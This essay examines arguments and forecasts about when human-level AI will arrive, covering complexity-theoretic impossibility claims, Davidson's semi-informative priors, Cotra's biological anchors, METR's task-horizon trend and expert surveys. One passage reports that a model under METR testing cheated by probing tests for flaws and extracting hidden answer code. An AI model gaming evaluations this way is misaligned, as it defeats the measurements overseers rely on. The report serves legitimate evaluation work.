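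### The charge that it is faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter of the book edited by Eden and colleagues, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the harsher criticism that belief in a singularity within a century is fideistic, meaning that people believe something momentous with little or no evidence. They compare it to belief in the miracles of Christianity, because both are beliefs in something momentous, unseen and far away in time. They don't say that a singularity would be supernatural.

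"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" allows two respectable grounds for believing in the Singularity, which are direct observation and a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. It accepts that the argument of Good and Chalmers is valid but denies that its premises are probable, because the human mind might do things that no ordinary computer can, AI had made little visible progress, and nobody had explained how greater-than-human intelligence would differ from human intelligence.

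The first reason is weak even if they are right about the mind. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, though as far as anyone knows ordinary computation could account for all of them. It could also allow for intelligence well above Einstein's. The third reason requires more than is necessary. Chess programs win, so we know they are stronger than the world champion without needing a theory of what chess talent is.

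The second reason was the most substantial in 2012, but it is much weaker now. The chapter's main example was that no machine could take a mathematical description of a simple function, of the sort given to beginners, and write a program to compute it. Language models now do this routinely, which should count as evidence for human-level AI to anyone who counted the earlier failure as evidence against it.

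Their criticism does work against people who are sure of a singularity and can't say why. But someone who gives it a 10 percent chance doesn't believe it will happen, so they only need a reason for choosing 10 percent rather than 1 or 50, not an argument with probable premises.

### Who makes the inference

Hardly anyone writes that human-level AI is near because it is possible. Vinge comes close when he claims that the singularity will happen if it can, but he supports this with an argument about competition, a version of premise 4. *The End Is A.I.*, an article in Popular Science, quotes his 1993 forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He based this bold forecast on trends in computer hardware, not on possibility alone.

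The slide from possible to near is easier to find in writing about consequences. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls it the "if and then" in *If and Then* (2007), a paper mostly about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A sentence begins with something that might happen and ends with what people must do about it now, as if the possibility were already a fact. One of his examples is the proposal that if machines gain more and more agency, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. Another is a newspaper article that predicted routine brain implants within thirty years and called the idea "anything but" far-fetched, on the grounds that other people were discussing even more extreme scenarios.

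Nordmann adds that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on remote possibilities. This seems too strict, because preparing for something doesn't imply that it is near or even likely. Chalmers argues that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment. His argument is sound if the 1 percent estimate is, but that estimate needs more support than the mere fact that a singularity is possible.

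Chalmers has been accused of sliding from possible to likely. In a post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had given no reasons for his premises in a talk and had left it to his listeners to disprove them. That may have been true of the talk, but Chalmers's paper argues for each premise separately, and it claims only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries. He accepts that the gap between existing AI and human-level AI may cast doubt on forecasts of years, and perhaps of decades. Over centuries, it is much easier to grant that somebody will find a method and pay for it, so his argument needs only a weak form of the missing premises.

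Most technical forecasters start from trends in computing power, measurements of what AI systems can do, or surveys of researchers. These may be poor guides to when human-level AI will arrive, but they are evidence about methods, costs and effort.

### The converse error

An invalid step from possible to near doesn't show that human-level AI is far away. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within twenty years before hearing a popular argument for it should return to 10 percent, not zero, after learning that the argument is worthless.

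Critics of the inference often make this mistake. Pigliucci was right that extrapolating a trend is risky when nobody understands what causes it. But he also suggested that AI had little progress to show "likely for the very good reason" that human intelligence may not be algorithmic, and he offered no more evidence for this than he accused Chalmers of offering. The science writer Michael Shermer (2012) joked in *In the Year 9595* that "we are 10 years away … and always will be". Repeated failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust the next forecaster, but the claim that human-level AI will always be 10 years away requires a separate argument.

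Bar-Hillel made the same mistake about translation. He was right that the early systems could not understand "pen" and that their builders were nowhere near success in the 1960s. But he generalized from the few programs he could think of to every possible one. He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" would ever understand the word, and he dismissed the idea of a machine with encyclopedic knowledge as "utterly chimerical".

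Hubert Dreyfus, who warned against the first-step fallacy for decades, made a similar mistake. According to Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus argued that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled robot arm to be quick enough for ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented a robot arm that plays at about an amateur level.

Showing that human-level AI is far off would require evidence against at least one of premises 2 to 5. The strongest such evidence would be a proof that no method of a certain type could ever be practical, however clever its designers.

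## Whether learning human-level intelligence from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) believe they have proved that using machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, to train a machine on human behavior until it behaves like a person would take an astronomical amount of work. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so they grant that human-level AI is possible in principle.

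### How work grows with the size of a problem

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. If the input has *n* parts, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps when *n* is 100, which takes a millisecond at a billion steps a second. A method that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, which would take the same computer 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than *n* raised to some fixed power, and intractable otherwise.

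Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would provide fast methods for thousands of problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists therefore believe that no such method exists. Nobody has proved this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, so van Rooij and colleagues don't prove outright that their problem takes this long.

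### Dr Ingenia's task

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who trains an AI on examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia can keep drawing examples free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

In the problem that the authors call AI-by-Learning, Dr Ingenia has to find a program that behaves like a person slightly more often than random guessing would. The program can be at most *K* bits long, where *K* represents the available memory. If *B* is the set of possible behaviors and *B*ₛ contains the ones that people might show in situation *s*, then the program *A* has to satisfy

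Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the success rate of guessing, and ε(*n*) is the required margin for situations up to *n* bits long. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*. For example, if people might show two of ten possible behaviors, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², a program passes if it succeeds 20.01 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia only has to find such a program with some probability δ(*n*), which can be as small as the margin.

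The authors also guarantee that a suitable program exists and allow it to run quickly, so the only difficulty left is finding it.

### The reduction

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example pairs a string of *n* bits with a single bit. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some fast program of at most *k* bits always predicts the single bit correctly, or no program of that size is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = ½, the excess over one half is about 0.1 percent when *n* is 100 and about one part in 10^30 when *n* is 10,000.

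Perfect order can be hard to tell from almost complete disorder, because the output of a short program can look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't have the program, much as an encrypted message does. There are about 2^*k* programs of up to *k* bits, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *k* grows. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.

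Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviors, and set *K* equal to *k*. Guessing is then right half the time.
2. Run the learning method many times, so that each run produces a program.
3. Test every program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If it does clearly better than one half, answer "perfect". If not, answer "chance".

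If a perfect program exists, each run has some probability of producing a program that beats guessing. Even if that probability is only 1 percent, the chance that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the other case, no program of the allowed size can do noticeably better than guessing, so the answer will almost certainly be "chance". All four steps take polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, so AI-by-Learning has none either. The paper calls this result the Ingenia Theorem.

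They regard the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia and want far more than a tiny margin over guessing. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that don't even approximately reproduce human behavior. They think it astronomically unlikely that anything built in the next few decades will be like a human mind, or even like one general capacity such as language or reasoning. Engineers couldn't get around the theorem by building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

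### Arbitrary data and human data

The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. In step 2, the learning method has to work on whatever examples come with Perfect-vs-Chance, and these may have nothing to do with people. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses the same symbol for the distribution of human behavior and for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn well from human behavior but fail on many of the other distributions, and then it could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

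Human behavior is far from arbitrary. When people play chess, for example, they follow the rules, which exclude most possible sequences of moves.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would apply to tasks that computers can already learn. Nothing in it is specific to human behavior, so it would work equally well for the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Learning to classify those photographs would then be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical for trivially simple situations, but this network's input was about 1.2 million bits per photograph. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to separate dark images from bright ones by their average brightness, which is certainly easy.

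The argument for intractability confuses the worst case with the actual case. When a problem is NP-hard, every fast method fails on some inputs (assuming P ≠ NP), but a fast method might still work on all the inputs that anyone cares about. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of yes-or-no variables can be set so that a given set of conditions all hold. SAT is NP-hard in general, but if no condition involves more than two variables, a simple method solves it quickly, even with millions of variables. Showing that a particular SAT problem is hard requires looking at its structure, and so does showing that learning from human behavior is hard.

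Encryption is a useful contrast because its designers deliberately choose hard cases. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equaled NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

This also undermines the claim of a lower bound. Dr Ingenia's task is simplified in several ways, but requiring a method that copes with arbitrary data may make it harder.

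### What learners assume in advance

Every learning method favors some patterns over others before it sees any data. Researchers call this its inductive bias, and no method can learn without one. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of a million inputs, and a learner has seen the answers for all but one. Two rules fit those answers, one giving yes for the last input and the other giving no. If both are equally likely, any learner will be right half the time.

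*No free lunch* theorems generalize this result, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses them to argue that "general learning" has no meaning apart from a particular range of tasks. This rules out a machine that learns everything equally well, but human-level AI only needs to learn what people can learn, in the world they live in.

The 2012 network had a bias that suited photographs, since it looked for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Some evidence suggests that today's models also pick up suitable biases during training. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review from May 2026, reports that trained models come close to ideal prediction on several simple kinds of structured data. They do worse when new data differ from what they were trained for, and human behavior is much more complicated than any of these test cases. The review therefore supports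 the idea that structure makes learning practical, but it doesn't settle whether human behavior has enough of the right structure.

### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human-level intelligence from data is tractable, and he thinks someone could at least try to prove that it isn't. They would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behavior, which nobody has. They would then have to show that learning from this particular kind of data is hard, even for methods whose biases suit it.

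One possible shortcut is to look for a part of human behavior that machines can't learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms, such as the hash functions used in cryptography, scramble their input so thoroughly that examples reveal almost nothing about the method. But people have limited working memory, so they usually need pen and paper to follow such algorithms. If the training data include their intermediate steps, the algorithm may be much easier to learn, and if the data include a computer program for it, learning it is very likely practical. Other unlearnable parts of human behavior are irrelevant because people can't learn them either. For example, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key.

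### The authors' answers

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. That restriction matters mathematically, but it still allows endless data that no person would produce.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, an earlier paper that van Rooij co-wrote, offers a better answer. It deals with simple rules of thumb, such as guessing that the more famous competitor will win. It's easy to describe an environment where this rule works, namely one where famous people usually win. But the fact that the rule works there doesn't mean evolution has a practical way to discover it. Similarly, there may be a bias that makes human behavior easy to learn, but engineers may be unable to find it. Guerzhoy accepts that they might never find one.

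This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that learning human-level intelligence from data is intractable. Children learn to behave like people within about twenty years, so a suitable set of biases exists, and evolution produced it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy 2026) argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. That seems too quick because, as with the evolutionary argument for possibility, we would find ourselves on a planet where the event had happened however rare such planets were.

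In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" by machine learning. They treat the theorem as established and don't address Guerzhoy's objection. They also extend their pessimism beyond machine learning, citing work by Patricia Rich with de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij on how hard it is to infer mental processes from behavior. That work also analyzes a general problem, so the argument again requires showing that human minds are among the hard cases.

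The published wording is milder than the draft's. The draft says that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way, while the published article says that they "cannot realistically" do so in a reliable, domain-general way. A footnote in the draft concedes that they may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". This is sensible, but it doesn't fit the theorem very well, because the proof doesn't distinguish narrow human tasks from broad ones.

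### Predictions about current systems

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing systems don't meet even Dr Ingenia's standard of beating chance by a small margin. This is hard to believe for written language. A language model chooses each word or part of a word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and it often picks the one the human writer used. Random guessing would be right less than once in ten thousand tries.

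The authors reply to such apparent successes that more rigorous tests reveal errors no person would make. Such tests often do, which is a good reason not to treat a language model as a model of the human mind. But any system that had learned a lot and still had more to learn would also make errors, so these errors are not evidence that the task is intractable.

Even a repaired theorem might not reveal much about systems of a given size. Intractability concerns how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer without limit. A method that takes 2^(*n*/1,000,000) steps is exponential, but it needs only two steps when *n* is a million. The essayist Gwern argues more broadly in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that pessimists about AI who rely on complexity theory ignore such constant factors, the extra resources available to machines, and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can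 bring.

The theorem is also about imitating people, whereas human-level AI only has to do their work. The best chess programs beat every human player without playing like one. Developers now train language models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and a model can get better at these without further examples of human behavior. A system could behave unlike a person in most situations and still be an excellent AI researcher.

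The authors have a stronger case when they criticize people who call human-level AI inevitable. They argue that nobody can guarantee success without a method that provably works in a realistic amount of time, and Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists. But someone who says only that human-level AI will probably arrive within twenty years doesn't need a guarantee, just as the Wright brothers didn't need proof that they would fly.

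## How dates for human-level AI are estimated

The simplest way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive uses little more than the number of years researchers have tried and failed to build it. Other forecasters also use estimates of how much computing a brain does, measurements of what AI systems can do, or the opinions of people who work in the field.

### Counting the years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a field of research. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built human-level AI yet. Davidson estimated the probability this person should give to its arrival by a given date.

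He started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance seemed equally likely at the start, then after *n* failures the chance of success next year is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance of success by 2036 is about 20 percent.

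Davidson considered this much too high, because the same rule gives the researchers of 1956 an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects don't go nearly that well. So he replaced the 2 with a number that reflects how hard the task looked beforehand:

chance of success next year = 1/(*n* + 1/*p*)

Here *p* is the chance of success that a sensible person would have given to the first year of research. The chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + 1/*p* + *m* − 1).

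Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300. In 2026, after 70 years of failure, this gives a probability of success of 1/370 for the next year and 10/379, or about 2.6 percent, for the next ten years. The ten-year probability is 10/179, or about 5.6 percent, if *p* is 1/100, and just under 1 percent if *p* is 1/1000.

Seventy years without success lower the estimated yearly chance of human-level AI only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson concluded that a probability much below 5 percent for 2036 must rest mainly on a belief, formed before anyone had tried, that the work would take hundreds or thousands of years.

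Davidson then had to choose *p*. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, which took a median of 75 years. In his formula, the chance of success reaches one half after 1/*p* − 1 years, so this list alone would suggest a *p* of 1/76. But the list leaves out goals that nobody reached. He also considered technologies that change work as much as human-level AI would. If these appear less than once a century, *p* should be below 1/100. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and called all his arguments for it fairly weak.

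A year may also be the wrong thing to count, since AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1970. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a certain percentage increase in the total amount of research, or in the compute that goes into the largest systems. This raises the probability whenever the input is growing faster than it used to. Suppose, for example, that growth in compute speeds up enough for each year to contain four trials instead of one. The next ten years then contain forty trials, and with *p* = 1/300 the chance of success is 40/409, or almost 10 percent. Davidson's own central figures for 2036 were 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted research and 15 percent when he counted compute. He combined them, allowed for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other assumptions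 that he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent for 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model on the forum LessWrong, called the model useless because there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson's answer is that the formula doesn't need real trials and can be read as a spread of guesses about how much total effort developing human-level AI will take. This seems right, but it doesn't make *p* any easier to choose.

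The model's main limitation is that it doesn't account for how good AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from human level. The omission now probably makes them too low, because the person in isolation hasn't heard that computers write programs and prove new theorems. The 2.6 percent is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but that describes hardly anyone in 2026.

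### Turning brains into dates

Ajeya Cotra's method uses more evidence. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when people could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Holden Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describes this as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated compute as the key bottleneck, so she could forecast a measurable quantity instead of an invention.

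She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes as much computing as a brain does while growing up, plus an allowance for worse design | 5% |
| Evolution | It takes as much as all animal nervous systems did while evolution produced ours | 10% |
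| Genome | The AI has about as much adjustable information as the human genome | 10% |
| Neural network, short | A network as powerful as a brain learns from examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium | The same, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long | The same, with examples that last weeks or years | 15% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | 10% |

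The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, it does about 10^24 in its first thirty years (roughly a billion seconds). Cotra raised this to about 10^28, because human-built systems are usually less efficient than natural ones. The evolution anchor is around 10^41 operations.

The neural network anchors depend mostly on how long it takes to find out whether the AI did well. Suppose a network does 10^16 operations per second and needs 10^15 examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^31 operations. If the network has to work for a day before it gets any feedback, training takes almost 100,000 times as many operations.

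Cotra then estimated how quickly the amount of computation people could afford would reach the amount needed for training, as chips became cheaper, algorithms became more efficient and budgets grew. Suppose training takes 10^33 operations and the richest project can afford 10^25. The affordable amount must double about 27 times, which takes 27 years if the three trends together double it every year. A true requirement a hundred times larger would add fewer than seven years. Large errors about the brain therefore cause fairly modest errors in the date, provided that the trends continue.

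Cotra's median estimate in 2020 was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. She moved it to 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In November 2023 she guessed that AI would be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs by about 2036, though that is a somewhat different event.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in different ways, and he argued that the same is true of computation. How much compute AI needs depends on the algorithm, and the right algorithm might need vastly less than any of the anchors. He also cited an earlier attempt by Hans Moravec, who in 1988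 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that supercomputers would match human intelligence by about 2010. Supercomputers reached the estimated computing power on schedule but did not match human intelligence.

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for limiting the range of reasonable dates (*"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cold Takes). For example, if even as much computation as evolution performed might become affordable within a century, it is hard to be confident that AI will take much longer than that.

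Yudkowsky is right that you can't tell from an anchor which algorithm will work. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, about twenty times the unadjusted figure for a human lifetime, and it still wasn't close to human level at some tasks. But compute has mattered a great deal, since much of the progress after 2020 came from training larger models on more data. Yudkowsky's objection also isn't a reason to expect human-level AI later. If a better algorithm could do the job with far less compute, human-level AI might come sooner than Cotra's median, as Yudkowsky suspected.

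### Measuring how long a task AI can do

In 2020 forecasters had to guess how far AI was from human level, because nobody had a scale that covered both weak and strong systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since developed such a scale, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, most of which involve programming, machine learning or computer security. A task's length is the typical time of the people who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

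chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. For example, if *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the system succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and four fifths of half-hour tasks, so its "80 percent horizon" is half an hour.

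The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

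| Model | Year | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the March 2025 paper in which METR introduced the method. The paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks and longer ones, put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023.

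METR's newest results, published on November 20, 2026, cover a set of tasks that includes much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

Going from a horizon of a working week (40 hours) to one of a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would have a horizon of a working year by the summer of 2028. At the slower average pace since 2019, it would get there in late 2029. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, concluded that the recent pace suggests a median of about three years to human-level AI. But the post also expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once the type of training responsible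 for the recent gains made up a large share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Doubts about extending the line

The calculation assumes that a horizon of a year amounts to human-level AI, and nobody knows whether it does. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used METR's trend to predict when AI would automate programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear what horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, had lowered his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The horizon is growing so fast that even a threefold change in the requirement moves the date by less than six months, so it matters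 much more whether the trend continues at the same rate.

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially and then levels off, would look the same early on. METR has seen no sign of leveling off, but it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will level off.

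The scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range in about 2023 and 2024, so progress in those years may have looked faster than it was. The unevenness doesn't explain the growth since then, which has been above half an hour.

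Errors in the human times matter fairly little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how these times are treated, for example by counting people who tried a task and failed. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. On the current trend, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in little more than four months, so an error of that size would shift the dates by only that much. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better people. If it did, those tasks are harder than their times suggest, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

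The measurements have also become less certain as AI has improved. Only 5 of the 228 tasks that METR used until the autumn took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66. The new set has longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a timed task.

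Some models also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model looked for flaws in the tests and in one case extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

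The most serious doubt is about the kind of task METR uses. Its original tasks have clear goals and answers a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train on, but most jobs aren't like that. For the November report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its own staff might use. Staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, however. The best design, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

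In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared, but warned that the speedup may not extend to work that is hard to check.

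*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon on real research tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 41 times, the horizon on real work would trail METR's trend by less than six doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the horizon on real work must be growing more slowly than METR's trend, and dates based on that trend have larger errors the further ahead they are.

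METR's trend is good evidence that AI will soon do very long programming tasks with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about when AI will do everything else.

### Asking the experts

Another approach is to ask AI researchers for their own estimates. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, researchers' answers to the same question had given a 50 percent chance by 2060.

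The researchers also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks, but the combined answer was 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks. The 69-year gap between the two wordings suggests that many respondents had no settled view and answered according to what the question brought to mind. The 2047 date does show that most researchers in 2023 didn't think human-level AI was centuries away, but it shouldn't be treated as a finding about AI.

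In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. This is some evidence against the premise that researchers already have a method. But the question did not cover dates, and someone who believes that one more idea is necessary can still expect human-level AI soon.

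In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, began a panel of more than 300 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The panelists considered several scenarios for 2030. In the one with the fastest progress, AI writes prizewinning novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. On average, the experts gave this scenario about a 23 percent chance, and gave 28 percent to the slowest, in which AI is still just a useful assistant.

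Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus use a much more exact definition. Their "general AI" has to pass a two-hour conversation test with skeptical judges, answer exam questions, write programs and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. In 2020 their median forecast was about fifty years away, and by early 2025 it was 2031. The robot requirement probably makes the date later than it would be for intellectual work alone.

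The boldest recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. They extended this and other trends in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. These methods share much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it would be if they were independent. The forecasters have thought about this for years and are better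 informed than survey respondents, but their views are no more independent, because they are a small group who talk to each other.

### What became of earlier dates

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and nonexperts gave similar dates, and the predictions people still believed resembled those that had already failed.

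It isn't surprising that expertise made no visible difference. People become good at predicting things when they find out quickly whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts that human-level AI will arrive in twenty years won't find out whether they were right until near the end of their career.

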